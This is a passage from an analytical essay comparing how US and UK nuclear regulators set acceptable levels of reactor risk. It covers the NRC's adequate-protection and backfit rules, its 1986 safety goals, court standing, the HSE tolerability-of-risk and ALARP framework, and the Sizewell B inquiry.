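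The NRC's *List of Regulatory Actions That Rely Upon the Qualitative Consideration of Factors* gives the legal basis for each order. The NRC classed the external-event measures and the vents as necessary for adequate protection, so it didn't have to show that they were worth the cost. Before the accident, it had treated plants without them as adequately protected. It changed its judgement because it had learned more about what could go wrong, not because the plants or the wording of the Act had changed. Supporters of case-by-case definition can fairly cite this as evidence that the system works. But it also means that, by the NRC's own later standard, the level of protection it required had been too low for years, and that it raised that level only after an accident in another country.

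The pool instruments did not fit neatly into either tier. The NRC called them a significant safety enhancement and gave itself an "administrative exemption" from the backfit rule. This let it require the instruments without finding them necessary for adequate protection or applying the usual cost test.

In 2013 the NRC went further and ordered vents that would still work after the core had been badly damaged. This time it used the upper tier and classed the change as a "cost-justified substantial safety enhancement". Yet the costs it could quantify exceeded the quantifiable benefits by $50 million to $77 million for reactors with one type of containment and by $45 million to $100 million for those with another. The NRC justified the order with considerations it had not quantified, including control of explosive hydrogen and the value of several independent layers of protection.

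So the cost test does not always favour the industry. The NRC can approve a measure whose estimated costs exceed its estimated benefits, just as it can spare a company an upgrade by finding that its plant is already adequately protected. In both tiers, the result depends heavily on the regulators' judgement.

The NRC can also lower the level of protection it considers adequate. In June 2026 it proposed to relax its rules on protecting plants from terrorist attack. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) called the aim "simply to save reactor owners money". The 1987 ruling would forbid the NRC from lowering the level of adequate protection if it gave that as its reason. But the NRC can lawfully conclude that a measure was never necessary for adequate protection, and then drop it because it costs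 too much.

### Who can take the NRC to court

Courts can keep the NRC within the statute only if someone is allowed to sue. A licence applicant can challenge the outcome. Anyone else must first persuade the NRC to admit them to the licensing case as an intervenor, which means showing a genuine dispute about a material question of law or fact.

In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court enforced this limit strictly. Interim Storage Partners had applied to store used reactor fuel in West Texas. A local landowner, Fasken Land and Minerals, asked to intervene, but the NRC refused and an appeals court upheld the refusal. A Texas state agency had only submitted comments. After the NRC granted the licence in 2021, Texas and Fasken sued, and a different appeals court cancelled it, ruling that the NRC had no power to license such a site.

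By six votes to three, the justices reversed that decision because neither Texas nor Fasken had been a party to the licensing case. They did not decide whether the NRC had the power to issue the licence. Someone whom the NRC refuses to admit as a party can ask a court to review that refusal, but cannot challenge the licence itself. The Court kept a very narrow exception for cases where an agency acts wholly outside its powers and against a specific prohibition. The outcome is awkward for anyone who relies on courts to keep the NRC within its authority, since the extent of that authority was the question in dispute.

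Companies and the public also have unequal access to backfit decisions. Under procedures the NRC adopted in 1986, a company could appeal at each stage if staff proposed a new requirement, while the public could not comment. The court threw out those procedures along with the 1985 rule, but UCS argued unsuccessfully in 1989 that their replacements still denied the public a proper say. People who think a plant needs a backfit can petition the NRC. A citizens' group in Charlevoix, Michigan, did so in November 1989, alleging that the NRC and the owner of the nearby Big Rock Point plant had misused cost-benefit criteria, according to the NRC's *Receipt of Petition for Director's Decision*. But if the NRC declines to act on such a petition, courts will generally not review its decision.

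In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court told courts to decide for themselves what a statute means. Under a doctrine named after the 1984 *Chevron* case, they had accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The change probably has a limited effect on adequate protection. Mikva had written in 1987 that the Act's treatment of cost was clear enough to give the same answer under *Chevron*, so the two-tier reading never depended on deference. But if a future NRC wanted to consider cost when defining adequate protection, it could no longer ask judges to defer to a new interpretation of the Act.

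The NRC probably still has discretion over how much safety the floor requires, because *Loper Bright* tells courts to respect a statute that gives an agency discretion, and "adequate" looks like a word that does so. The NRC has continued to win cases since that decision. In July 2026 a federal appeals court upheld its use of a generic environmental analysis when it renews licences (Patel, 2026, *Federal Court Upholds NRC's Generic Severe-Accident Review for Nuclear Plant License Renewals*). That case was about environmental review, so it is only indirect evidence of how judges would treat a dispute over adequate protection. A plant's neighbour who accepts the NRC's reading of the Act but thinks its engineers have set the floor too low would still have to persuade a court to overrule them on the engineering.

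## Setting a numerical goal by expert commission: the NRC's 1986 safety goals

The NRC has never defined adequate protection, but in 1986 it published numerical goals for how safe reactors should be, as many engineers had wanted. A regulator that licenses a plant accepts some risk on behalf of the people living nearby. If it never states how much, nobody can dispute the amount or check that the next plant gets the same treatment. Supporters of a published number also thought experts should set it, because experts know what reactors can achieve and what analysts can calculate.

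A panel led by the physicist Herbert Kouts stated this view well in the NRC's *Workshop on Frameworks for Developing a Safety Goal* (1981), the record of a meeting in Palo Alto, California. The panel expected numbers to protect people indirectly, by making regulation "less capricious and more objective". It accepted that the numbers would need political consensus, and wanted them clear enough for "a reasoned political test". But it thought the NRC's job was "to protect the public and not to satisfy it", and warned that licensing doctors through public hearings would favour charming quacks.

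### From trial goals to policy statement

No statute required the goals. After Three Mile Island, the Kemeny commission and the NRC's own inquiry told the NRC to explain more clearly how safe it thought reactors should be. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards recommended numerical goals in May 1979, and the commissioners invited it to develop the idea. The committee had already suggested in 1976, in answer to questions from Congress, that an accident as serious as the crash of a mid-sized airliner should happen less than once in a million reactor-years.

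The committee's trial goals of October 1980 were more elaborate than anything the NRC later adopted. For each main risk, the committee set an upper limit, beyond which a plant would be unacceptable, and a lower goal. It estimated that pollution from coal plants killed between 10 and 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours, a little over a year's output from a large reactor. It therefore set the upper limit for delayed cancer deaths from nuclear power at 10, the bottom of coal's range, and the goal at two. The limits for early deaths were five times stricter. Even a plant that met the goals would have to make further improvements if they cost less than $1 million per cancer death avoided, or $5 million per early death.

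The committee also gave extra weight to accidents that kill many people at once by raising the number of early deaths to the power of 1.2. An accident with 1,000 early deaths counts as about 4,000 deaths, while 1,000 accidents with one early death each count as 1,000. According to the NRC's history of the goals, the committee treated the choice of such criteria as mainly a social and political task.

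The industry had its own proposals. The Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade association, suggested a yearly risk of death below 1 in 100,000 for the most exposed neighbour. It wanted the NRC to use such limits to judge its general rules, not as licence conditions for each plant. Chauncey Starr of the Electric Power Research Institute, which does research for utilities, argued that owners would often want more safety than the public demanded, to protect their investment. Two engineers at General Atomic, a reactor company, drew up alternative limits for large accidents. For an accident expected once in 10,000 reactor-years, one version allowed 100 cancer deaths and the other allowed 0.1, because they put different emphasis on avoiding risk.

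Kouts's panel found most of the proposed limits remarkably similar, although the proposers had used largely arbitrary criteria. The panel took this as a sign that much of the work was done. But the proposers may simply have shared an engineer's sense of what existing plants could meet. A second panel at Palo Alto, under the economist Lester Lave, was less satisfied. It thought deaths and illness were too narrow a basis for a socially desirable decision, and the NRC had to involve everyone with a stake in the outcome. It called the advisory committee's draft an exemplary beginning that the NRC could not accept as written.

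The NRC held another workshop that July, issued a draft for public comment in February 1982 and held four public meetings. The commissioners worked on the wording themselves. The NRC's *Revised Safety Goal Policy Statement* (1983), a memo from its policy staff, notes beside each change the transcript page where the commissioners had discussed it. Several numbers did not survive the drafting:

| | 1982 draft | 1983 trial version | 1986 statement |
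|---|---|---|---|
| Area for the cancer objective | 50 miles | 50 miles | 10 miles |
| Large-scale core melt, per reactor-year | Below 1 in 10,000 | Below 1 in 10,000 | No number |
| Spending to avoid one person-rem | $1,000, to go beyond the goals | $1,000, mainly where a plant misses a goal | No number |
| Risk "as low as reasonably achievable" | Included | Dropped | Dropped |
| Large release, per reactor-year | No number | No number | Below 1 in 1,000,000, for further study |

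(A person-rem is a dose of 10 mSv to one person, or the same total spread over several people.)

From March 1983 the NRC tried out the goals for two years. During the trial, its staff could not use them in licensing and no one could litigate them in its hearings. Staff compared the goals with a few past decisions and found them broadly consistent, although the result depended on how they applied the goals and treated uncertainty. Keeping the goals out of hearings prevented companies and opponents from relying on untested numbers. But it also prevented intervenors from testing those numbers through cross-examination, which they had used to expose the weaknesses in the AEC's core cooling rules. In its 1985 policy on severe accidents, the NRC recorded environmental groups' complaints that it relied too much on probabilistic risk assessment, especially in combination with the safety goals.

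The commissioners reached agreement in late June 1986, two months after Chernobyl, as their chairman, Nunzio Palladino, was retiring. The new chairman, Lando Zech, signed the statement, which the NRC published in August. Commissioners James Asselstine, Frederick Bernthal and Thomas Roberts concurred, but Asselstine and Bernthal added separate views in which they said the statement should have gone further. Asselstine wanted containments to fail in fewer than one in 100 severe core-damage accidents. Bernthal wanted national targets of no more than one severe core-damage accident in 100 years on average, and no more than one with substantial damage outside the plant in 1,000 years.

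Congress did not vote on the goals and has neither written them into law nor overturned them. When it told the NRC in 2019 to create a new licensing framework for advanced reactors, it again left the NRC to decide how much risk was acceptable. This silence is weak evidence that the goals passed the political test Kouts's panel had in mind. Congress may have been content with the numbers, but legislators also had little reason to object to a policy statement that binds nobody.

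### The goals in numbers

The 1986 statement has two qualitative goals. The first is to protect members of the public well enough that individuals "bear no significant additional risk to life and health" from the operation of nuclear plants. The second is that the "societal risks to life and health" from that operation should be "comparable to or less than" the risks of generating electricity with "viable competing technologies", and should not be "a significant addition to other societal risks".

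Two quantitative health objectives serve to judge whether plants meet the goals:

- **Prompt death.** For "an average individual in the vicinity of a nuclear power plant", the risk of prompt death from reactor accidents should not exceed 0.1 percent of the combined risk of prompt death from the "other accidents" that Americans generally face.
- **Cancer.** For "the population in the area near a nuclear power plant", the risk of fatal cancer from the plant's operation should not exceed 0.1 percent of the combined risk of fatal cancer from "all other causes".

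Around the time the NRC was drafting the goals, an American had roughly a 5 in 10,000 chance of dying in an accident each year and a 2 in 1,000 chance of dying of cancer. The objectives therefore come to:

5/10,000 × 0.001 = 5 in 10 million a year for prompt death

2/1,000 × 0.001 = 2 in a million a year for cancer

Analysts average the first risk over everyone who lives within a mile of the site boundary. If nobody lives there, they assume one person lives a mile away. They average the cancer risk over people within 10 miles. The 1983 version used 50 miles, which would have lowered the average by including many people who lived too far away to receive much radiation.

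The NRC chose 0.1 percent because it thought the ratio low enough that people near a plant would have no special concern about it. It added that a somewhat higher risk would not necessarily be significant. The advisory committee's expertise was useful for deciding where early deaths would happen and how far to average the cancers. It could not show that 0.1 percent was a better choice than 1 percent or 0.01 percent. (Whether a comparison with other risks can justify any limit is a separate question.)

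The advisory committee pointed out in 1985 that the cancer objective, despite its wording, limits individual risk rather than total harm to a population, because it takes no account of how many people an accident affects. At a risk of 2 in a million a year, a plant with 10,000 people within 10 miles would cause an average of 0.02 cancer deaths a year among them, while a plant with a million people within that distance would cause two a year and still meet the objective. The committee's 1980 proposal would have treated those two plants differently because it limited deaths per unit of electricity.

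Because the objectives are percentages, the permitted risk rises when more Americans die in other ways. Federal statistics show about 87,000 accidental deaths in 1992, an unusually safe year, in a population of 255 million. That would put the prompt-death objective at 3.4 in 10 million. By 2023 accidental deaths had risen to about 223,000 in a population of 335 million, largely because of drug overdoses:

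223,000/335,000,000 × 0.001 = 6.7 in 10 million

The permitted risk had almost doubled, for reasons unrelated to reactors. It fell to about 5.8 in 10 million in 2024, when accidental deaths dropped to about 197,000. The cancer death rate has changed less, and the roughly 613,000 cancer deaths in 2023 give an objective of 1.8 in a million.

In practice the NRC avoids most of this drift. Industry guidance from 2019, which the NRC has endorsed, still uses 5 in 10 million and 2 in a million. Keeping these numbers fixed is sensible, since an overdose epidemic is a poor reason to accept more reactor risk, but it replaces the ratio the commissioners adopted with numbers that do not appear in their statement.

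### Simpler numbers and the release guideline

To check a plant against the health objectives, analysts have to extend a risk assessment to model weather, evacuation and deaths. The NRC wanted measures that didn't require those steps. The commissioners had removed the core-melt figure from the 1986 statement, but in 1990 they endorsed a core damage frequency below 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year as a useful benchmark. It has since become one of the main numbers the NRC uses in decisions about operating reactors.

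The guideline for large releases caused more trouble. The 1986 statement proposed that a large release of radioactive material should happen less than once in a million reactor-years, but did not define "large". In 1989 staff suggested defining it as any release that could cause an early death outside the plant. The commissioners knew that this made the guideline stricter than the health objectives, but thought the difference was within a factor of ten. In 1993 staff reported that the guideline would be several orders of magnitude stricter, however they defined a large release.

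An invented example shows how the gap arises. Suppose 1,000 people live within a mile of a plant, and a release happens once in a million years and kills one of them. The average person's yearly risk is then:

1/1,000,000 × 1/1,000 = 1 in a billion

That is 500 times lower than the prompt-death objective of 5 in 10 million. A release counts as large if it could kill one person, but the health objective averages the risk over everyone living nearby, most of whom may be upwind or already evacuated.

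In June 1993, the NRC stopped trying to define a large release. For operating reactors, it later turned to large early release frequency, which covers only major releases before people nearby can evacuate. Staff set the guideline for this frequency at 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year, which existing assessments suggested would satisfy the prompt-death objective of 5 in 10 million per year. Dividing the objective by the guideline implies that the average person within a mile would have about a 5 percent chance of dying promptly in such a release.

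The advisory committee had insisted that a substitute should not be so strict that it amounted to a new policy. This was reasonable, because the commissioners had chosen the health objectives deliberately, and a technical shortcut should not tighten them a hundredfold. However, the 1986 statement still contains the figure of 1 in a million. In *Modified Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement*, William Travers (2001), then the NRC's top staff official, proposed replacing it with the newer benchmarks and stating plainly that the safety goals are "not limits". The commissioners declined to issue the revision and have not changed the statement since 1986.

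### What the NRC left out

The NRC excluded sabotage and the theft of nuclear material from the safety goals because it had no basis for measuring those risks. It also excluded the fuel cycle, which includes making fuel and dealing with it after use, saying it had studied those risks separately and found them quite small. Routine emissions count towards the goals in principle, but the NRC considers them too small to need checking at each plant.

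Land contamination is probably the most serious omission. The advisory committee discussed the loss of farmland or an important aquifer in 1980 but could not find a sound basis for a limit. In 2000, NRC staff again advised against a numerical goal, because they could not adequately predict contamination far from a plant. They suggested a general statement that there should be no adverse impact on the environment, but the commissioners rejected that wording.

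The Fukushima accident reopened the issue. It forced a mass evacuation but caused no early radiation deaths among the public, so it would barely count against the prompt-death objective. In 2012 most of the advisory committee wanted the NRC to explore changes to how it treated economic consequences, possibly including a policy on property damage similar to the safety goals. The commissioners only updated their guidance on cost-benefit analysis. They said economic consequences did not have the same regulatory standing as adequate protection of health and safety.

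The goals also apply to each plant separately, whereas Bernthal's national targets would have covered the whole fleet. With about 100 reactors, one severe core-damage accident in 100 years works out at 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, the benchmark the NRC now uses. The Atomic Industrial Forum had reasoned similarly in 1981, when it chose a core-damage limit that would keep accidents like Three Mile Island to one in several decades across the expected number of reactors.

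### How the NRC uses the goals now

The commissioners decided in 1990 that staff should use the goals to judge regulations in general, not to decide whether to license a particular plant. The upper limits in the 1980 proposal had therefore disappeared, and a plant that misses a goal does not automatically lose its licence. The same year, the commissioners noted that a sample of plants had done better than the health objectives required, but they did not tighten the objectives. Reactor designers were already aiming for a core damage frequency of 1 in 100,000 in new plants, and the commissioners applauded this but refused to make it a requirement.

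The goals affect existing plants mainly through two kinds of decision. One is whether to require a backfit that goes beyond adequate protection. Staff use the goals to screen whether the extra safety would be substantial. A cut in core damage frequency of at least 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year clearly qualifies. A plant whose total frequency is already below that level cannot achieve such a cut, so staff need to make a more detailed case for the backfit. The goals therefore limit how much safety the NRC demands as well as how much risk it accepts.

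The second kind of decision arises when an owner wants to change the terms on which the NRC licensed a plant. The NRC's guide for these cases is *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions*. When staff developed the approach in 1997, they expected the owner of a plant with a core damage frequency above 1 in 10,000, or a large early release frequency above 1 in 100,000, to propose only changes that did not increase the risk.

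The NRC came close to making the health objectives binding in Part 53, an optional set of licensing rules for new reactors, including those not cooled by ordinary water. Staff drafts from 2020 on would have required applicants to show that their plants met the objectives. The four commissioners then in office rejected that requirement. *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (White 2024), published by a group that promotes advanced reactors, argues that it would have forced every applicant to produce a detailed probabilistic risk assessment, even where a simpler method could show that the plant was safe.

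The final rule took effect on April 29, 2026. Applicants must propose an overall measure of risk and a target for it, and the NRC must approve both. In its reply to public comments, the NRC (2026) described the health objectives as one acceptable choice and said that no single requirement determines whether a plant is safe enough. It also said it wanted flexibility because some designs, such as molten salt reactors, may have no meaningful equivalent of core damage. In August it published a draft guide to acceptable measures, *Comprehensive Risk Metrics and Associated Risk Performance Objectives for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (2026).

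The Union of Concerned Scientists objected that the requirement was too subjective and would make it harder to ensure that new reactors were as safe as existing ones. Another commenter, who wanted more help for applicants, complained that the NRC could hold similar companies to different standards. Both objections had merit, because consistency was one of the main reasons for publishing numbers.

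The second commenter also argued that Congress had already set acceptable levels of radiological risk in its 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act, and that the NRC should follow them. The NRC replied that the Act did not change its authority to set safety standards, and that it could regulate by risk without defining adequate protection.

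## Setting limits and explaining them to the public: the UK tolerability of risk framework

British regulators also chose their own numbers, but they gave the public a larger part in judging them. Kouts's panel had told the NRC that its job was to protect the public, not to satisfy it. HSE, by contrast, wrote in its guide to the risks of nuclear power stations that final judgements about whether a risk is tolerable are "not matters for experts alone". It said they also belong to the people who bear the risk, who are entitled to the best technical advice about it.

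HSE's argument starts from whether people choose the risks they face. A rock climber can decide whether the climb is worth the danger, but someone who lives near a reactor usually had no say in whether it was built. Regulating a risk shifts it from some people to others, so HSE thought society should settle such questions the way it settles other large redistributions of burdens and benefits, through public discussion, elected institutions and the law. People can't take part in that discussion unless somebody tells them plainly what the risks are.

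Many experts disagreed. According to HSE, some thought that risk estimates were too uncertain and too hard for most people to understand. Others said openly that the public only wanted to hear that there was no risk, and that discussing the figures would stir up objections to things that didn't really bother anyone. HSE answered that many people were bothered. It published the guide after Sir Frank Layfield, the inspector at the Sizewell B inquiry, recommended one. But HSE proposed the limits itself, and it never explained what would count as the public rejecting them.

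### Tolerable risk and the duty to reduce it

In HSE's vocabulary, people *accept* a risk when they are prepared to take it more or less as it is. They *tolerate* a risk when they live with it for the sake of some benefit, trust that somebody is controlling it properly, and expect further reductions where possible. HSE used this distinction to divide risks into three regions:

- **Unacceptable.** The risk is so high that nothing can justify it in ordinary circumstances. The operator must reduce it whatever the cost, even if that puts the company out of business.
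- **Tolerable.** The activity may go ahead, but only if the operator has made the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP.
- **Broadly acceptable.** The risk is so small that the regulator need not ask for further improvements, provided the operator keeps it there.

The ALARP duty is older than the three regions. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires employers to protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable", which courts interpret in line with *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949). The employer has to compare the risk with the money, time and trouble needed to remove it, and may refuse a safety measure only if the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk. An ordinary cost-benefit test would let the employer refuse any measure whose cost exceeded its benefit.

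Courts have never said how large a disproportion is "gross", and neither HSE nor the industry wanted them to. ONR's guide for inspectors, *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, cites figures that John Locke, a former head of HSE, suggested at the Sizewell B inquiry. For risks to workers, Locke thought a company should spend up to three times the value of the benefit. For risks to the public, he suggested a factor of about two where the risk was low and about ten where it was high.

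The factor rises because HSE expected operators to make a greater effort to reduce a risk as it approached the limit. Research on what people will pay for safety gives this some support, since they seem to value a given reduction more when they already face a higher risk. Greater effort near the limit also has a practical purpose, because a small error in the calculation could mean that a plant's real risk is above the limit.

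An invented case shows how the test works. A reactor has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of an accident that would eventually kill 500 people. An extra valve would cut that chance to 1 in 1,000,000 for the plant's remaining 30 years. It would cost £500,000, including the electricity the company couldn't sell while fitting it. The expected number of deaths averted is:

0.000009 × 500 × 30 = 0.135

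In 1992 the Department of Transport valued the prevention of one road death at £660,000, and HSE treated this as a minimum for other risks. The benefit is then:

0.135 × £660,000 = about £89,000

The valve costs between five and six times that amount. With a factor of two, the company would have to spend up to £178,000 and could refuse to fit the valve, but with a factor of ten it would have to spend up to £891,000 and so would have to fit it. The outcome therefore depends on the factor, which no statute or court has fixed.

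The choice of what to count can matter even more. ONR usually expects the calculation to include the cost of cleaning up outside the plant. If the accident would also cause £5 billion in damage, the valve averts a further £1.35 million of expected loss and is worth fitting without any multiplier. (The American flood wall, which cost $30 million and brought a benefit of $9 million, failed the NRC's cost test. With a British factor of ten, the owner would have had to build it.)

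In practice, inspectors rarely decide by calculation. ONR tells them to ask what more the company could do and why it shouldn't. They normally begin with relevant good practice, the precautions ONR recognises as sufficient in similar cases. A company can't use a cost-benefit calculation to justify an intolerable risk or poor engineering, and it can't use lack of money as an excuse.

### The grounds for the numbers

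HSE set its limit for workers at a yearly risk of death of about 1 in 1,000, roughly the most that any large group of British workers already accepted. Only fishermen and a few small groups, such as divers, helicopter pilots and demolition workers, faced more. HSE estimated that each millisievert (mSv) of radiation carries a 5 in 100,000 chance of fatal cancer, so a worker reaches the limit at a dose of 20 mSv a year. The Health and Safety Commission, which oversaw HSE, had recently brought in guidance that in effect limited workers to that dose. The law still allowed 50 mSv in a year, a risk of 1 in 400.

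For the public, HSE divided the workers' limit by ten, which gave 1 in 10,000 a year. Workers know about the risk and have some choice about running it, whereas neighbours have no such choice and some are especially vulnerable to radiation. These are good reasons for a stricter limit, but they don't justify the specific factor of ten. HSE wrote only that it "seems clear" that the public's limit should be at least ten times lower, and added that 1 in 10,000 happened to match the average risk of dying in a traffic accident. After the Hinkley Point C inquiry, HSE adopted a stricter benchmark of 1 in 100,000 for new nuclear stations.

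HSE set the broadly acceptable level at 1 in a million a year, about the same as the risk of being electrocuted at home. It argued that a risk this small doesn't worry people or change how they behave, as long as it brings some benefit and somebody takes proper precautions. HSE estimated that most people living near a plant that met its design principles would be at or near this level, and that a handful might be slightly above 1 in 100,000.

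The limit of 1 in 10,000 fits awkwardly with HSE's definition of tolerability, under which people tolerate a risk in return for a benefit. They might tolerate more risk from a plant that supplies a city's electricity than from one that makes something trivial, yet HSE applied the same limit to any large plant in any industry. It had little choice, because it had left Parliament and the public to weigh the benefits of nuclear power. The limit therefore reflects the most risk HSE thought anyone should have to bear from any industry, not how much people would tolerate for nuclear electricity.

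### The comparison with Canvey Island

A limit on individual risk does not restrict how many people one accident can kill, so HSE also looked at disasters that Britain already guarded against. Canvey Island, on the Thames, had a cluster of petrochemical installations near homes. HSE had studied them and required improvements, after which it put the chance of an accident with more than 1,500 casualties at about 1 in 5,000 a year. The designers of the Thames Barrier had to keep the chance of a freak tide overtopping it below 1 in 1,000 a year. HSE inferred that society would tolerate at most a 1 in 1,000 chance a year of a major disaster, and that society tried to keep the risk lower than that. Society might reasonably demand a lower risk from nuclear power, which it could choose to do without.

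HSE then chose a hypothetical nuclear accident about as serious as the one envisaged at Canvey. It would kill between 100 and 1,000 people, most of them through cancers years later. Although this is fewer than the casualties envisaged at Canvey, the nuclear accident could also make land and buildings unusable, and people may dread radiation more than fire.

In 1988 HSE proposed that one considerable accident in 10,000 years, from a whole programme of modern reactors, would be just tolerable. It thought that 20 reactors might have about a tenth of Canvey's risk, or 1 in 50,000 a year, which was well inside the limit. But the calculation took little account of human error. In 1992, after making more allowance for it, HSE estimated that a programme of 20 to 50 modern reactors would have about the same risk as Canvey. That implies a risk for each reactor of between:

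1/5,000 ÷ 20 = 1 in 100,000 a year

1/5,000 ÷ 50 = 1 in 250,000 a year

A programme as risky as Canvey would have about twice the risk that HSE had called just tolerable four years earlier, though a factor of two means little in estimates this rough. HSE nevertheless gave up setting a limit for the programme as a whole and decided to limit the risk of a major accident at each plant instead. It explained that nobody knew how risky future designs would be, and that competing companies might propose new stations one at a time.

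Canvey was also an awkward benchmark because HSE had deliberately estimated its risk on the high side. This is sensible when the aim is to make a plant safer, but it makes the standard too lenient when other plants are judged against the estimate. HSE thought some of its comparison figures might be up to ten times too high. If Canvey's true risk was 1 in 50,000, a reactor programme with a true risk of 1 in 5,000 would be ten times as dangerous as the site it was supposed to match.

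HSE defended the comparison by pointing out that public inquiries, ministers and Parliament had all examined the Canvey work. A 1991 study of the transport of dangerous substances relied on that scrutiny when it took the level of risk at Canvey as the most that any local community should face. But officials and politicians had been deciding what to do about an existing industrial site, not choosing a national standard for reactors.

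### From limits to inspectors' targets

Inspectors judge designs against a manual called the Safety Assessment Principles. ONR's *Risk-informed regulatory decision-making* (2024) explains how the three regions became nine numerical targets in that manual. Each target concerns a different kind of risk, such as the dose to a worker or the chance of an accident that could kill 100 or more people. A Basic Safety Level marks the boundary between unacceptable and tolerable, and a Basic Safety Objective marks the boundary between tolerable and broadly acceptable. The objective for the dose a plant gives any member of the public in normal operation, for example, is 0.02 mSv a year. On HSE's cancer estimate, that is the same as its broadly acceptable risk:

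0.02 × 5/100,000 = 1 in 1,000,000 a year

ONR expects a new plant to meet the levels, and to meet the objectives where reasonably practicable. The risks from most activities at nuclear sites fall between the two, so ONR spends most of its effort checking whether the operator has done everything reasonably practicable to reduce them. If a plant exceeds a level, ONR considers shutting it down. It may let the plant continue if the operator has no reasonably practicable way to reduce the risk soon but has a clear plan to reduce it later. Stopping work at some old waste stores would not make them safer, because the hazard is the material inside them.

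Only the levels that come from radiation dose limits are legally binding. The others are ONR policy, and no statute requires a risk to be tolerable. An operator can therefore do everything reasonably practicable, as the law requires, and still run a risk that ONR calls unacceptable. An operator whose risk is broadly acceptable can also break the law by ignoring a cheap improvement, although ONR would probably not pursue the matter.

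ONR also says that it has no authority to weigh national interests such as cutting carbon emissions or "keeping the lights on". It can take some account of government policy, and of whether delay at one site would increase the risk at another, but only after deciding whether the operator has met the ALARP duty.

### British and American numbers

The British limits look much looser than the NRC's safety goals, but the two countries measure different things:

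| Yearly risk of death | Whose risk, and from what | Role |
|---|---|---|
| UK: 1 in 10,000 | Any member of the public, including the most exposed, from one plant | Upper limit |
| UK: 1 in 100,000 | The same | Benchmark for new nuclear stations |
| UK: 1 in 1,000,000 | The same | Below this, the regulator does not usually ask for more |
| US: 2 in 1,000,000 | Fatal cancer from a plant's operation, averaged over people within 10 miles | Goal for judging rules in general |
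| US: 5 in 10,000,000 | Prompt death in a reactor accident, averaged over people within a mile | Goal for judging rules in general |

Britain's upper limit is 50 times the American cancer goal, but the limit applies to the person at greatest risk, while the goal applies to the average risk among people within 10 miles of a plant, most of whom live much farther from it. Suppose a new plant gives its nearest neighbour a risk of 1 in 50,000 a year and people within 10 miles an average cancer risk of 1 in a million. The plant would meet the American goal, but the neighbour's risk would be twice the British benchmark. If the neighbour's risk were 1 in 100,000 and the average 3 in a million, the plant would meet the British benchmark and miss the American goal.

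The two countries also use their numbers differently. A British operator whose plant is below the upper limit must still look for further improvements and make them unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. The NRC uses its goals partly to decide when it need not require more. Calling either country's standard stricter based on the numbers alone would therefore be misleading.

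### Who approved the British limits

The Health and Safety Commission had a chairman appointed by a minister and nine members representing employers, employees, local authorities and the public. HSE wrote the guide, and ministers answered for it in Parliament. In March 1988 Viscount Davidson told the House of Lords that HSE had published it on February 4 as a contribution to public discussion (Hansard 1988). The government had put a copy in the Library of the House, but Parliament did not vote on the numerical limits. It had enacted the duty to do whatever is reasonably practicable, so ALARP has a democratic authority that the limits lack.

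By late July, 24 organisations and individuals had sent in comments, according to a written answer from the energy secretary, Cecil Parkinson, in Hansard (1988). The Commission had sent ministers its response the day before that answer. It agreed with its advisory committee on nuclear safety that the proposed levels should be tolerable for Britain's present and planned pressurised water reactors, as long as strict regulation continued.

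Twenty-four replies is embarrassingly few for a regulator that wanted the people at risk to share in the judgement. A critic could say that so few replies can't show what millions of people would tolerate, and that people who comment on a technical document probably have a professional interest in it. On this reading, an expert regulator proposed the limits, an expert committee endorsed them, and the consultation added little more than the appearance of public consent. The Commission did not publish the comments until November, four months after it had given ministers its own view.

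HSE could reply that a consultation is not a vote, and that one organisation may represent thousands of members. Layfield had asked for the document only as a first step towards public and parliamentary debate. The Commission published every comment it received and promised to review the guide, and the Hinkley Point inquiry later examined the guide in detail. People may also care more about a particular plant than about a risk figure. In the same exchange in the Lords, Davidson confirmed that a test at the Trawsfynydd nuclear station in North Wales had been postponed because of local concern.

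This is a good defence of HSE's openness, but it doesn't show that the public agreed to the limits. People may stay silent because they agree, because they don't care or because they have never heard of the document. HSE itself was sometimes reassured by silence. It wrote in 1992 that there was "little sign of serious challenge" to its similar criteria for other hazards, except sometimes when industry objected to the cost.

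ONR can still change most of the numbers without a vote in Parliament. In July 2026 it proposed replacing the safety objectives with "Regulatory Focus Levels", below which inspectors should not ask for further improvements. ONR (2026) would raise the yearly dose figure for a member of the public in normal operation from 0.02 to 0.1 mSv, which on HSE's cancer estimate would raise the corresponding risk from 1 in a million to 5 in a million. ONR said it had considered likely doses around nuclear sites and how accurately anyone can measure them. Those are reasonable grounds for deciding where to send inspectors, but they have little to do with what people living near the sites would tolerate.

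The public had less than eight weeks to respond. ONR asked 31 questions, including whether the new values would make regulation "more proportionate" at very low doses, but it did not ask how much risk people were willing to bear. It planned to publish the new principles by the end of 2026 and to update its risk framework after hearing from a government panel on tolerability. The panel is made up of experts, as was the advisory committee that endorsed the limits in 1988.

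## Contesting the risk at a public inquiry: Sizewell B and Hinkley Point C

At a British public inquiry, people can question whoever chose a risk limit, whereas a consultation only lets them object to the limit. The company that wants to build the plant calls witnesses, its opponents cross-examine them and call their own, and an independent inspector reports to the minister. Supporters of inquiries think a level of risk has more authority if it withstands this questioning. A regulator can leave the weak points of a calculation out of a published document, but its witnesses have to answer when a hostile barrister asks about them. People who still dislike the result at least know that somebody tried to find flaws in the argument.

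An inquiry can also weigh a station's cost and benefits, which a safety regulator can't. HSE assessed the danger from reactors and left the benefits to Parliament and the public. The inquiry's inspector hears evidence on the danger, the cost and the need for electricity together, and can judge whether a particular station is worth its risk.

### The Sizewell B hearings

The Central Electricity Generating Board (CEGB) wanted to build a pressurised water reactor at Sizewell, on the Suffolk coast. The type was common abroad, but Britain had until then chosen gas-cooled reactors. The CEGB needed the energy secretary's consent, and Sir Frank Layfield, a planning barrister, held an inquiry into the application from January 1983 to March 1985. It sat for 340 days, heard 195 witnesses and received more than 4,000 letters of objection, according to *Meeting of closed minds* (Kay, 2001). The safety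 volume of Layfield's report, *Sizewell B Public Inquiry* (Layfield, 1987), covers leukaemia near the site, emergency plans, war and sabotage.

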